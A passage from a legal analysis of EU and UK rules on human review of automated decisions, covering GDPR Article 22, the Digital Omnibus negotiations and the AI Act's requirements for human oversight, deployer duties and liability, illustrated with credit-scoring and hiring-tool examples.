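A bank can't read this judgment as setting out its own duties, because the judgment interprets a directive on mass surveillance by the state. But most of what the Court required follows from the purpose of a review and has little to do with air travel. A bank that gives its reviewers no criteria and keeps no record of what they did will find it hard to prove that a review took place. The Court's point about opaque systems is more awkward for banks, because the GDPR doesn't prohibit machine-learning credit models, yet a bank's reviewer may understand one no better than a border officer would.

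### The explanation a person needs to contest a decision

Article 22(3) gives the applicant a right to contest the refusal but doesn't mention an explanation. The preamble does mention one, and scholars argued for years about whether this amounted to a right. The Court of Justice largely settled the matter in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet assessed her automatically as not creditworthy enough.

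The Court derived a right to an explanation from Article 15(1)(h), which grants the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" that was also at issue in SCHUFA. It connected this right to Article 22(3), reasoning that people who can't understand why they received a decision can't properly state their view of it or contest it. The agency had to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step would be enough, because the explanation has to be concise and intelligible.

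The Court suggested, for example, telling people how much different data would have changed the result. The bank might tell the applicant that it would have approved her loan without the two missed payments in March. If she did make those payments, she now knows what to dispute. This helps less if the data are correct and she objects to the rule itself, because she still won't know why two missed payments outweigh ten years of punctual ones.

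Controllers often object that an explanation would disclose trade secrets. Under the judgment, they have to submit the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests in the individual case. Austrian law had excluded access as a general rule whenever a business secret was at risk, and the Court found this incompatible with the GDPR. (The AI Act contains its own right to an explanation for some decisions based on high-risk systems.)

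Because the explanation depends on the right of access, changes to that right also affect human review. The Digital Omnibus's proposed GDPR amendments, still under negotiation, would let controllers refuse more access requests. In the Commission's version, they could refuse when people abuse the right "for purposes other than the protection of their data". AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that people could then request access only for data protection purposes. The loan applicant should still get access, since contesting an automated decision is a right under data protection law, but a bank could use the wording to dispute the request.

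The member states' draft of 22 June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), would instead require the controller to demonstrate an "abusive intention", such as provoking a refusal in order to claim compensation. It would also excuse small, low-risk businesses from telling customers things they probably already know, unless the business makes solely automated decisions about those customers.

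### Does the automation itself have to be necessary?

If Article 22(2)(a) of the GDPR requires only that the decision be necessary for the contract, nearly every automated credit decision qualifies, because a bank has to decide whether to lend. But almost none qualifies if the automation itself must be necessary, because a loan officer could have assessed the application given enough time.

The data protection authorities leaned towards a strict reading. In its guidelines, the Working Party interpreted necessity narrowly, so an automated decision isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would achieve the same goal effectively. It accepted, though, that sheer volume can make routine human involvement impractical, as in its example of the oversubscribed job. The Court of Justice later took a strict line on a related provision, Article 6(1)(b), which allows organisations to process data when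 this is necessary for a contract. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21, 2023), it held that the processing must be objectively indispensable to the contract, with no workable, less intrusive alternative.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to settle the question in favour of automation by allowing a decision to count as necessary for a contract "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means". The accompanying recital 38 would require a controller with several equally effective automated solutions to choose the less intrusive one. The controller would compare automated solutions only with each other, whereas the authorities' test depends on comparing them with a human decision-maker, such as a loan officer.

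Business groups welcomed the change because it offers legal certainty. Under the strict reading, a bank that automates its refusals can never be sure that a regulator won't identify an affordable way for people to decide instead. There are few contracts that a human could not decide on, so an exception limited to those would almost never apply. Customers also benefit from an immediate answer, and the European Banking Federation's 2017 argument about biased human decisions supports the change too. These arguments show that automated decisions can be useful, but the GDPR's legislators required them to be "necessary".

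EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights organisations, argued that the change would greatly expand controllers' discretion. It warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment, credit and access to services, and that human intervention might become a formality. AK Europa also listed easier automated decisions among its objections.

EDRi's first prediction seems sound, since the amendment would remove the main legal obstacle to automating decisions about contracts. The second is less certain, because the Commission did not propose to weaken the right to human intervention. For example, a bank might refuse 10,000 applicants a year after clerks glance at each file. If it automates the refusals, 200 applicants might ask for a review, and an experienced loan officer might spend an hour on each. Those 200 are better off than before. The other 9,800 lose only a brief check,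 but some of them had a good case and didn't know they could ask for a review. If the clerks had been checking files carefully, the loss would be much greater.

### How the member states rewrote the proposal

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, removed the amendment, then brought it back in a weaker form. Its first compromise text, *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), is dated 20 February. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the apparent removal of the change to Article 22's structure.

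In April, the Presidency, the member state that chairs the Council's meetings, reinstated an amendment. It explained why in a note to the other governments, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). Several delegations had asked it to preserve Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Presidency therefore restored the reference to a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and wrote that the three exceptions "remain as under the GDPR". The clarification that a human alternative doesn't rule out contractual necessity moved to recital 38. In May, the Presidency added the right to that recital, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. The Council's further note of 11 June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), recorded no new changes to Article 22 or the recital.

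The draft of 22 June shows the Council's changes alongside the Commission's wording. With those changes, paragraph 1 again gives people a right not to be subject to a solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, "unless such processing" meets one of the three conditions. The Council deletes the Commission's phrase beginning "regardless of whether". The safeguards move to paragraph 2 and the rule on sensitive data to paragraph 3, with only their cross-references changed. A person refused by a program would have the same right to human intervention as today.

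At present the decision must be necessary for the contract, whereas the June draft requires "such processing" to be necessary. A lawyer for the applicant could argue that this means the automated processing, as the strict reading requires. The bank's lawyer would cite recital 38, under which a controller may automate a decision that a human could also make. Recitals guide interpretation but do not bind as articles do, so a court would have some freedom. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised the Council's compromise more generally for moving reforms into recitals and regulators' guidance, where they no longer had the force of operative law.

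The governments did not adopt the June draft. It came off the agenda after Germany and seven other member states wanted more time, according to *Digital Omnibus* by AAVIT, a Czech technology association. Ambassadors examined a new compromise on 7 October and agreed the Council's negotiating mandate, document 14756/26, two weeks later. The text is 179 pages long, according to Rijo (2026) in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*.

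Anyone relying on the June wording of Article 22 should compare it with document 14756/26, because other compromises from the spring did not survive. In June, the Presidency still refused to put a legal basis for AI training into the GDPR's articles and left it in a recital. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that it was back as an article by October. The clarification on contractual necessity had also moved from an article to a recital.

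The European Parliament has not adopted a position, and Rijo reports that negotiations can begin only once it has. In June, Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report that largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). This draft does not bind Parliament, whose members have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package. The privacy organisation noyb rated 248 amendments from the centre-right EPP group as weakening privacy. *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) described the camps in Parliament in early October as still far apart. Cornelißen expects Parliament to adopt its position in February 2027, so the present Article 22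 will remain in force for some time.

### The British alternative

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposes. It kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which took effect in February 2026. Organisations may now take most significant decisions by machine on almost any of the ordinary legal bases for processing personal data. For example, a British bank can rely on its legitimate interests if the applicant's interests don't outweigh them. It doesn't need the applicant's consent or proof that the decision is necessary for a contract.

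Decisions that use sensitive data remain restricted. They require either explicit consent or a substantial public interest, and in the second case the decision must also be necessary for a contract or have a legal basis. The Act also bars solely automated decisions that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a new list of purposes, such as preventing crime, that organisations can pursue without weighing their interests against the individual's.

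In return for this freedom, organisations must give people information about every significant decision of this kind and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These safeguards apply even when a statute authorises the decision, whereas in the EU a statute authorising such a decision might not provide for human review. British law therefore gives people more protection on this point, but it doesn't describe the reviewer's work any better than Article 22(3) does.

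The Act defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", and organisations must consider how far profiling determined the result. Ministers can make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, on what does or doesn't count as meaningful involvement in particular cases. They could require that reviewers have time and information. They could also declare a quick check sufficient, and the safeguards would then no longer apply to decisions checked that way.

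For a refused loan applicant, the UK and EU rules differ little in practice. She can demand a human review under either, and if the Commission's amendment becomes law, a German bank will have to prove little more than a British one before it automates the refusal. The rules differ more for organisations that have no contract with the person and no prospect of one. In the UK, a fraud-prevention service that blacklists people automatically can rely on its legitimate interests. In the EU, it must find a law that authorises the blacklisting, obtain explicit consent from the people concerned, or argue that its decision is necessary for their contracts with someone else.

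## What must a high-risk system let its overseers do?

A human reviewer can work only with the information and controls that the software provides. Article 14 of the AI Act regulates that software, so it applies primarily to the company that designs it.

Suppose the employer in the earlier example uses a screening tool, which is a high-risk system, to reduce its 10,000 applications to a shortlist of 200. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical tool of this kind. The tool extracts details from each CV, converts these and the job description into lists of numbers, scores how well the two match, and ranks the candidates to produce a shortlist. Recruiters then make the final decision.

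### Oversight as a design requirement

Article 14(1) of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems that people can oversee effectively, and this duty expressly covers the interface. If the screen shows recruiters only the 200 candidates on the shortlist, they would never see a mistaken rejection, so a line in the manual telling them to check the results doesn't satisfy the duty.

The Act doesn't define "effectively". It could mean that overseers have the functions they need, or that typical overseers catch a reasonable share of the errors. An inspector can check the functions against a list, but measuring how many errors people catch requires a trial with real recruiters and a decision about what share is reasonable. The second reading, which is stricter, fits the purpose of the article better, since an override button that nobody uses doesn't reduce risk. But a provider has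 much more control over what recruiters are able to do than over what they do, and the detailed requirements in paragraph 4 concern what they are able to do.

Article 14(2) aims oversight especially at risks that remain after the Act's other requirements are met. If the tool marks down everyone with a career break, the provider should therefore correct the scoring rather than rely on recruiters to notice the pattern. Some errors will still get through. Punzi and colleagues note that details are hard to extract from CVs because layout and phrasing vary so much. The tool might scramble a two-column CV and miss ten years of engineering experience, but a recruiter who opens the original file will easily see the problem. Oversight also has to address reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a recruiter using a tool designed for sales jobs to rank nurses.

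Under Article 14(3), the provider of the hiring tool could build in a delay before rejection emails go out, instruct the employer to have recruiters read 50 randomly chosen rejected applications each week, or do both. The Act doesn't say that built-in measures take priority. Instructions are cheaper to write than software, and the employer does the work. A draft European standard on human oversight may restrict this choice. The German edition, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has one clause on when providers may leave measures to deployers and another on limits to the remaining risk.

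### Understanding the system and reading its output

Article 14(4) lists five things that the provider must enable overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Under point (a), they must be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and to monitor its operation. The designer of the hiring tool might give recruiters a page listing what it is known to handle poorly, such as two-column CVs and foreign qualifications. Monitoring also requires figures on the whole process. A recruiter who reads 20 files a day won't notice that the rejection rate for graduates of one university has risen from 60% to 95%, but a dashboard can flag the change.

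Different overseers need information presented in different ways. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), gives the example of a system that proposes amounts of financial aid for families. Its guideline on Article 14 recommends that the officials responsible see, in plain language, how accurate the predictions are and whether similar families receive similar predictions. The technicians need the same information in technical terms.

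The Act leaves open how much understanding is proportionate. AESIA writes that overseers should understand a system's capabilities and limitations "in detail", which goes further than the Act. A recruiter probably needs to know how often a hiring tool wrongly rejects people, but not how many layers its neural network has. The Act also doesn't specify whether overseers must monitor a system continuously or can check it once a week.

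Point (c) requires that overseers be able to interpret the output correctly. One common scoring method, cosine similarity, measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. A score of 0.83 means that the model represents the CV and the job description as similar, but a recruiter could easily mistake it for an 83% chance that the candidate will do the job well. The designer can prevent this by labelling it as a similarity score and showing that the candidates in places 200 and 201 scored 0.831 and 0.830. AESIA also recommends counterfactuals, which would tell the recruiter what change in a CV would have put the candidate on the shortlist.

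The provider may not be able to explain the score. Older tools that counted weighted keywords were comparatively transparent but captured meaning poorly. Many newer ones rely on a general-purpose model from another company. Punzi and colleagues note that the provider of the hiring tool remains responsible for meeting the high-risk requirements even if that company doesn't supply the technical information it needs. The employer may then struggle to oversee the tool meaningfully. A language model can also produce a fluent justification that doesn't describe how the score was produced. Recruiters can at least check the justification against the CV if the interface displays the relevant passages beside it.

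The wording of Article 14 doesn't clearly rule out the argument that "proportionate" excuses a provider from making scores interpretable if it chose a model it couldn't interpret. That would be an odd result, but point (c) refers to the interpretation tools "available".

### Staying aware of automation bias

Point (b) requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. The simplest measure is a warning on the screen, but recruiters will probably stop reading it within a week. A designer could instead hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a first impression of the CV. This takes longer, and it works only for the files that the recruiter opens.

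AESIA suggests a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong results so the deployer can check whether people notice them. In its example of a smart insulin pump, the system proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must recognise the error, mark it and enter the correct dose. The hiring tool could give an obviously qualified candidate a very low score. The provider would supply this mode for test environments only, because a deliberate error in live use could harm someone. The deployer would use it before introducing the system and for training.

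Such a test reveals more about overseers than a signed statement that they have read about automation bias. But people look more carefully when they know they are being tested, and the test may contain many more errors than a normal working day. If one result in five is wrong during the test, recruiters learn to expect mistakes. They may pay much less attention in ordinary use, when one in 200 is wrong.

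The Act doesn't specify whether the provider has to test for automation bias or only warn about it, and critics doubt that a provider can be responsible for an overseer's state of mind. The draft standard has separate clauses on awareness of the bias and on testing for it.

### Overriding one result

Under point (d), overseers must be able to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or to "disregard, override or reverse" its output. The Act doesn't define these verbs. In hiring, a recruiter might disregard a score by judging the CV without it, override it by adding a rejected candidate to the shortlist, and reverse it by withdrawing a rejection already sent. To allow this, the designer has to include a searchable list of rejected candidates, a way to change the shortlist and a way to correct sent messages.

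AESIA distinguishes a "human in the loop", who must step in before each action takes effect, from a "human on the loop", who can reverse the system's actions afterwards. It usually recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses, even when there are many cases, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to reverse.

This recommendation goes beyond Article 14, which doesn't require anyone to approve each rejection. Following it would also take 500 hours if a recruiter spent three minutes on each of the 10,000 applications, so the employer would lose most of the time the tool was supposed to save. A provider could argue that it is proportionate for recruiters to check only borderline scores and a random sample of the others. That argument is weaker if the tool often makes gross errors, such as scrambling CVs, because these can push a strong candidate far below the borderline.

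"As appropriate and proportionate" also doesn't specify how easy an override has to be. If recruiters can accept the whole shortlist with one click but have to write 200 words to change it, they can still override the tool, but few will when they are busy. Asking for a brief reason is easier to defend, since it creates a record. AESIA recommends that the system log both the action it proposed or carried out and the action the person took. Uber failed to produce this sort of evidence in the Amsterdam appeal.

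### Stopping the whole system

Point (e) requires that overseers be able to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. An override changes the result for one candidate but not how the tool assesses the next. Stopping the tool affects everyone whose application it would have processed, including those it would have assessed correctly.

Suppose an update stops the tool from recognising foreign degrees, and it gives 300 candidates a score near zero. Recruiters who could only override results would have to find and correct these scores one by one while more applications came in. If they could only stop the tool, they would have to interrupt all hiring to correct one person's result after a CV was scrambled, and stopping it would not help the 300 candidates already rejected. The designer should therefore let overseers retrieve every result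 since the update and reverse them together.

Recruiters are likely to notice such a failure first, but if any recruiter could stop the whole tool, a single click could halt hiring in 12 countries. A provider might let any recruiter pause the tool for one vacancy and let only a manager stop it entirely. Whether that is appropriate depends partly on how quickly the manager can be reached on a Saturday night, when the tool is still sending rejections.

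AESIA says that every system needs a mechanism for immediate deactivation, whatever its level of autonomy. It also mentions a business continuity plan, which allows the process to recover. For the employer, this means having people who can read applications while the tool is off. A company that has reduced its recruiting team to two may have a working stop button but too few people to read the applications once the tool is stopped.

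### What is a safe state?

The system must "come to a halt in a safe state", but Article 14 doesn't define "safe state", a term from machine safety. The designer has to consider what would happen to people if the system did nothing. A factory press is usually safe when it stops moving, but an insulin pump that stops may endanger a patient who depends on it. The pump's safe state might be a fixed dose set by a doctor, together with an alarm.

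For the hiring tool, a safe state could mean that it stops scoring applicants and sending emails, keeps all applications, and shows recruiters which ones it hasn't processed. The employer might also have to extend application deadlines. The stop would not be safe if the tool lost the unprocessed applications or rejected them by default.

The question is harder for an AI agent, which carries out a task in several steps and can use tools such as email and payment accounts. According to the legal blog Data Protection Report (2026), an organisation can become a provider by creating an agent for a high-risk purpose, such as sifting CVs. An employer that does this would then have to meet the design requirements of Article 14, even if another company developed the underlying model.

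Suppose the agent has emailed 60 rejections, invited 15 people to interviews, booked rooms for nine of them and paid a testing company €600. A recruiter then discovers that the agent used the wrong job description and presses stop. The agent can stop immediately, but the rejected candidates have read their emails and some may have accepted other jobs. Six of the people invited to interviews still have no room, and the testing company may not refund the €600.

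On a narrow reading, the agent is in a safe state once it takes no further action. This is easier to build and test, but it leaves the recruiter with a half-finished process. On a broader reading, the provider must also limit the harm that the agent's earlier actions can still cause. The aim of reducing risks to fundamental rights supports the broader reading. A provider cannot promise to undo everything an agent has done, but it can ensure that the agent leaves a complete list of its messages, bookings and payments, so that people know what to correct.

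Having the agent clean up after itself is risky, because apologising to 60 candidates and requesting a refund are new actions, and the recruiter has just stopped the agent for acting wrongly. A person or a separate, simpler program should handle them. The stop function should also work from outside the agent, by cutting off its access to email and payments and cancelling scheduled messages. The agent may also have passed tasks to other services, which can continue after it has stopped.

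Much of the protection therefore has to be in place before anyone presses the stop button. An agent that sends three rejection emails a minute will send 60 in the 20 minutes that a recruiter might need to notice the mistake. If the system holds every email for an hour, the recruiter can still cancel all 60. Spending limits and human approval for payments work in a similar way, but they make the agent slower. The draft standard has clauses on reaction time, cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, and the transition to a safe state.

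### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification. For example, where the law permits a stadium to compare visitors' faces with photographs of banned fans, at least two people must separately verify and confirm a match before staff turn anyone away because of it. The rule doesn't cover unlocking a phone with one's face. According to a recital, the system's operator can be one of the two people, and it may be enough for the system to record their separate checks automatically in its logs.

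The benefit of a second check depends on how independent it is of the first. Suppose a system produces 100 false matches and each checker fails to recognise 40% of them. With one checker, staff would wrongly turn away 40 people. If a second checker examined those 40 cases independently and also missed 40%, the number would fall to 16. But if the second checker followed the first half the time, 20 of the 40 errors would pass without a real check. The second checker would miss eight of the other 20, so staff would wrongly turn away 28 people. The second check would then prevent 12 errors, half as many as an independent one.

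Two people can also make the same mistakes without copying each other. Suppose half of the 100 false matches are easy enough that nobody misses them, while the other half are lookalikes in blurred pictures, of which each checker misses 80%. Each checker still misses 40% overall, but both miss the same 32 people (80% of 80% of the 50 difficult cases). Keeping the checkers apart doesn't help here, although better pictures might.

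A designer can at least prevent copying by hiding the first checker's answer from the second and blocking any action until both have responded. The draft standard has clauses on the independence of reviewers and on technical measures to prevent the use of unreviewed identifications. Requiring two confirmations also means losing more correct matches, because either checker can reject one. If each checker independently rejects 10% of the correct matches, the stadium loses 19% of them.

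EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person requirement where it considers the requirement disproportionate. A police officer who has seconds to decide whether to stop a suspect may have no time for a second opinion, but Article 14(5) doesn't limit the exemption to urgent cases. A legislature could also apply it to investigations in which detectives compare a recorded image with a database over several days. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry.

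### Standards and guidance

The Commission has not yet issued guidelines on how to comply with Article 14. According to *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026), its draft of May 2026 covers only which systems are high-risk, and guidance on the resulting obligations is to follow.

AESIA's guideline, revised in December 2025, came out of a Spanish pilot project in which companies, advisers and authorities worked together on compliance. It is not binding, and AESIA plans to update it for the Digital Omnibus. The guideline lists documents for providers to prepare, including descriptions of the forced error mode and the stop mechanism. It covers safe states only briefly and does not address how many errors overseers should be able to catch.

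A harmonised standard would carry more legal weight because systems that follow it are presumed to comply. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC gave the work to a joint committee of experts from industry, academia and civil society, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The committee originally planned a single document on logging, transparency and human oversight, which AESIA still cites, but has since split it into three. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité lists all three as under development.

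The part on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, appeared as a German draft on 7 August 2026, and DIN accepted comments until 7 October. The draft is meant mainly for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the British page on the same draft. Because it has to suit both hiring tools and insulin pumps, it may leave many decisions about proportionality to the provider's own risk assessment.

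ISO/IEC is also preparing an international standard, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), for organisations of all types. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) lists it and the European framework as future guides to compliance testing. Following the ISO/IEC standard would not by itself create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act.

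To make up for delays, CEN and CENELEC have adopted an exceptional measure that lets an AI standard skip the formal vote if the consultation on the draft has a positive outcome. Comments from the consultation then go into the next version, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). If the bodies use this route for the oversight standard, providers will get it sooner, but the first version may contain problems that commenters have already pointed out.

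Outsiders also struggle to follow the work. DIN charges at least €105.20 for the draft on human oversight. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency in how the standards bodies develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters for Article 14 because the human oversight standard could settle in practice what the legislators left open with "appropriate and proportionate".

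A published standard creates the presumption of compliance only once the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced on 30 July that the quality management standard had been published, and Digital Policy Alert reports that the Commission cited it on 14 October. If the oversight standard isn't ready by December 2027, providers of hiring tools will still have to comply with Article 14 and find another way to show that their designs do so.

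## Who must do the overseeing, and who answers when it fails?

A software company can give a bank a scoring program with a clear screen, an override and a stop button, but only the bank can decide who uses it and how many files they must get through in a day. Article 26 of the AI Act sets out the bank's duties as deployer. Like Article 14, it will apply to credit scoring and hiring from December 2027.

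### What Article 26 requires

Deployers must assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. A bank can meet some of these conditions without the others. An experienced loan officer is competent to judge an application, but without training she may not know that the bank's AI system handles short credit histories badly. She lacks authority if she needs a manager's signature to approve a loan that the system would refuse.

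The AI Act doesn't define "support", but the word most naturally covers time, access to the evidence behind a score and someone to ask. The support requirement is the closest the Act comes to regulating an overseer's workload. It hardly covers incentives, so a bank could give its officers plenty of time and still discourage overrides by making them justify each one.

Companies often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight, according to *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. A chart may show who has authority, but not whether they have the training or time to oversee the system.

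Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions for use. If the hiring tool's instructions call for a weekly check of 50 rejected applications, the employer must have someone read them. Article 26(3) lets the employer organise its own staff, so it can choose who reads the applications and when, but it must carry out the check even if it has too few recruiters.

The deployer must monitor the system in use. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. If a recruiter notices that the hiring tool no longer recognises foreign degrees, the employer may have to stop using it in the middle of a recruitment round, at considerable cost. The recruiter probably can't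 suspend the tool herself, so the employer can meet its duty only if her report quickly reaches someone who can.

A financial institution fulfils the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules that financial services law already imposes on it. The text doesn't make clear whether this also covers the duty to suspend, which is in the same subparagraph. The institution must still ensure that its overseers have competence, training, authority and support.

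Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months if they control those logs. Because the minimum is so short, an applicant who first consults a lawyer eight months after a refusal may find that the record of who looked at her file, and for how long, no longer exists. Deployers must also tell people when a high-risk system is used to help make decisions about them, and employers must inform affected workers and their representatives before introducing such a system at work.

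### Impact assessments and AI literacy

Some deployers must also assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. *Article 27* of the AI Act requires this of public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. *Recital 96* gives education, healthcare and housing as examples of public services. The bank in the loan example must therefore carry out an assessment, but an ordinary private employer with a hiring tool does not have to.

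The assessment must describe how the deployer will implement human oversight "according to the instructions for use". A bank could satisfy this by copying the provider's instructions into the form, since Article 27 doesn't require it to report how many errors the overseers catch. The bank must also describe what it will do if a risk occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedure, which is more demanding. It has to notify the authority of the results and update the assessment when circumstances change. In similar cases it may rely on an earlier assessment, including one by the provider, although a provider is unlikely to know how many files the bank's officers handle.

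The AI literacy duty in Article 4 is broader, because it applies to providers and deployers of any AI system and covers contractors as well as staff. White & Case concludes that the softer wording adopted in 2026 reduces the risk for businesses if an individual knows too little. The Bundesnetzagentur's *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator, warns that a lack of literacy can still count as a breach of a duty of care, especially if it leads to harm. The regulator therefore recommends that organisations keep records of their training, though the Act requires no certificate or standard course.

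### Who can prevent automation bias?

Article 14(4)(b), on automation bias, appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examined who can comply with it. They found nothing in the drafting history to explain why the legislators chose this bias over others, such as algorithm aversion, the tendency to distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a human.

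The clause addresses the provider, which controls the interface and the instructions. But psychological research also traces automation bias to tiredness, workload, task difficulty, training, the social environment and whether people have to answer for their decisions. With a scoring program, the bank controls most of these causes and the provider almost none. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore propose reading Article 26(2) together with Article 14, so that the "competence, training" and "support" a deployer owes its overseers include help against automation bias, as far as the deployer controls the causes.

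That reading is sensible, but a bank facing a fine could reply that the legislators named automation bias in the provider's article and not in the deployer's, and that courts are reluctant to punish anyone for breaching a duty the text doesn't state. An authority would have a stronger case if it argued that four minutes per file isn't "necessary support", whatever the psychological effect.

Laux and Ruschemeier also expect providers to treat the clause as a duty to display a notice. They reject this reading because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so somebody must check whether the warning has any effect. A stricter duty could, however, lead providers to design the screen to cast doubt on every result, if they are liable when overseers trust the system too much but not when they trust it too little. Overseers would then reject more of the correct results, which would harm the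 bank and applicants who deserved a loan. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have accepted some human error to keep humans in control of decisions.

Some systems fall outside both articles. Under Article 6(3), a provider can classify a system in a sensitive area as not high-risk if, for example, it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. The provider makes this judgement itself before the sale. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can give a decisive influence to a system meant only to support decisions, and they would require providers to check for this before claiming the exemption. The exemption isn't available for systems that profile people, so the makers of credit-scoring programs can't use it.

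### Why a breach is hard to prove

Suppose an authority suspects that a loan officer confirmed a wrong refusal because she trusted the score too much. It can't establish this from one decision, since she might have made the same mistake without the score. Psychologists detect automation bias by comparing many decisions under controlled conditions, and re-enacting a bank's review process would be slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier consider standardised tests, but point out that researchers still dispute how well the best-known test of unconscious bias predicts behaviour.

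They expect authorities and courts to rely mainly on expert witnesses who examine the working conditions. An expert could check the on-screen warnings and the time stamps in the logs. If an officer confirmed 40 refusals in a row after 11 seconds each, she can't have read the files. Such evidence proves haste more readily than bias, and the bank may answer that all 40 were obvious cases.

Sometimes nobody can say what the right decision would have been. Laux and Ruschemeier take an example from Langer, Baum and Schlicker in which a hiring tool's provider promises that every group's selection rate will be at least 80% of the highest group's. The tool then invites three of ten women and four of ten men. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which misses the target, but inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal. A recruiter who considers the selection fair may be biased towards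 the machine or may be right. The provider's 80% target doesn't settle the question, because EU discrimination law depends heavily on context.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the harmonised standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, and ideally to bind deployers as well as providers. Such standards would give experts a benchmark for judging a bank's procedures, but wouldn't show what an overseer was thinking.

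### One missed error

In March 2028, a scoring program recommends that a bank refuse a loan because two of the applicant's payments are recorded as missed. She paid on time, but the bank booked the payments to the wrong account. The payment history, one click away from the score, shows this. The loan officer has full authority to approve the loan, but she has 120 files to finish in eight hours and confirms the refusal without opening the history. The applicant borrows elsewhere and pays €4,000 more in interest.

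The provider could face a fine under the AI Act if its design made effective oversight too difficult. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to RGPD's copy of *Article 99*. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower amount applies. The provider will say that the history was one click away and that its instructions told officers to check it. An authority could answer that a program which relies on missed payments should display them beside the score. Other suppliers may also be fined. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* gives a version of the list of provisions that carry fines, and it includes Article 25(4), which covers the information that component suppliers must give the provider of a high-risk system.

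The bank faces the same maximum fine for breaching Article 26, and the case against it is stronger because it set the workload. When authorities set a fine, they consider the organisation's technical and organisational measures, whether it was negligent and what it did to limit the harm. They also consider fines that other authorities have already imposed for the same conduct. The fines in Article 99(4) don't cover Articles 4 or 27, so penalties for neglecting AI literacy or the impact assessment depend on national rules.

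The AI Act gives the applicant no share of any fine and no right to compensation, but Article 82 of the GDPR entitles her to compensation from the bank for financial or other damage caused by a breach. If the officer's check was so empty that the refusal was solely automated, the bank may have breached Article 22. If the officer genuinely considered the case, she can still argue that the bank used inaccurate data about her. Either way, to recover the €4,000 she must show that the bank would have approved the loan if the breach had not occurred. Regulators can also fine the bank up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for either breach.

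The bank can't avoid liability by blaming the loan officer. In *juris* (C-741/21, 2024), the Court of Justice held that a controller doesn't avoid compensation merely by showing that someone acting under its authority caused the damage. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (C-807/21, 2023), it held that a regulator can fine a company without first attributing the breach to an identified person. The software company usually won't be liable under the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier consider whether the provider and deployer might be joint controllers, but conclude that a company that only supplies the system normally has no influence on how the deployer processes the data.

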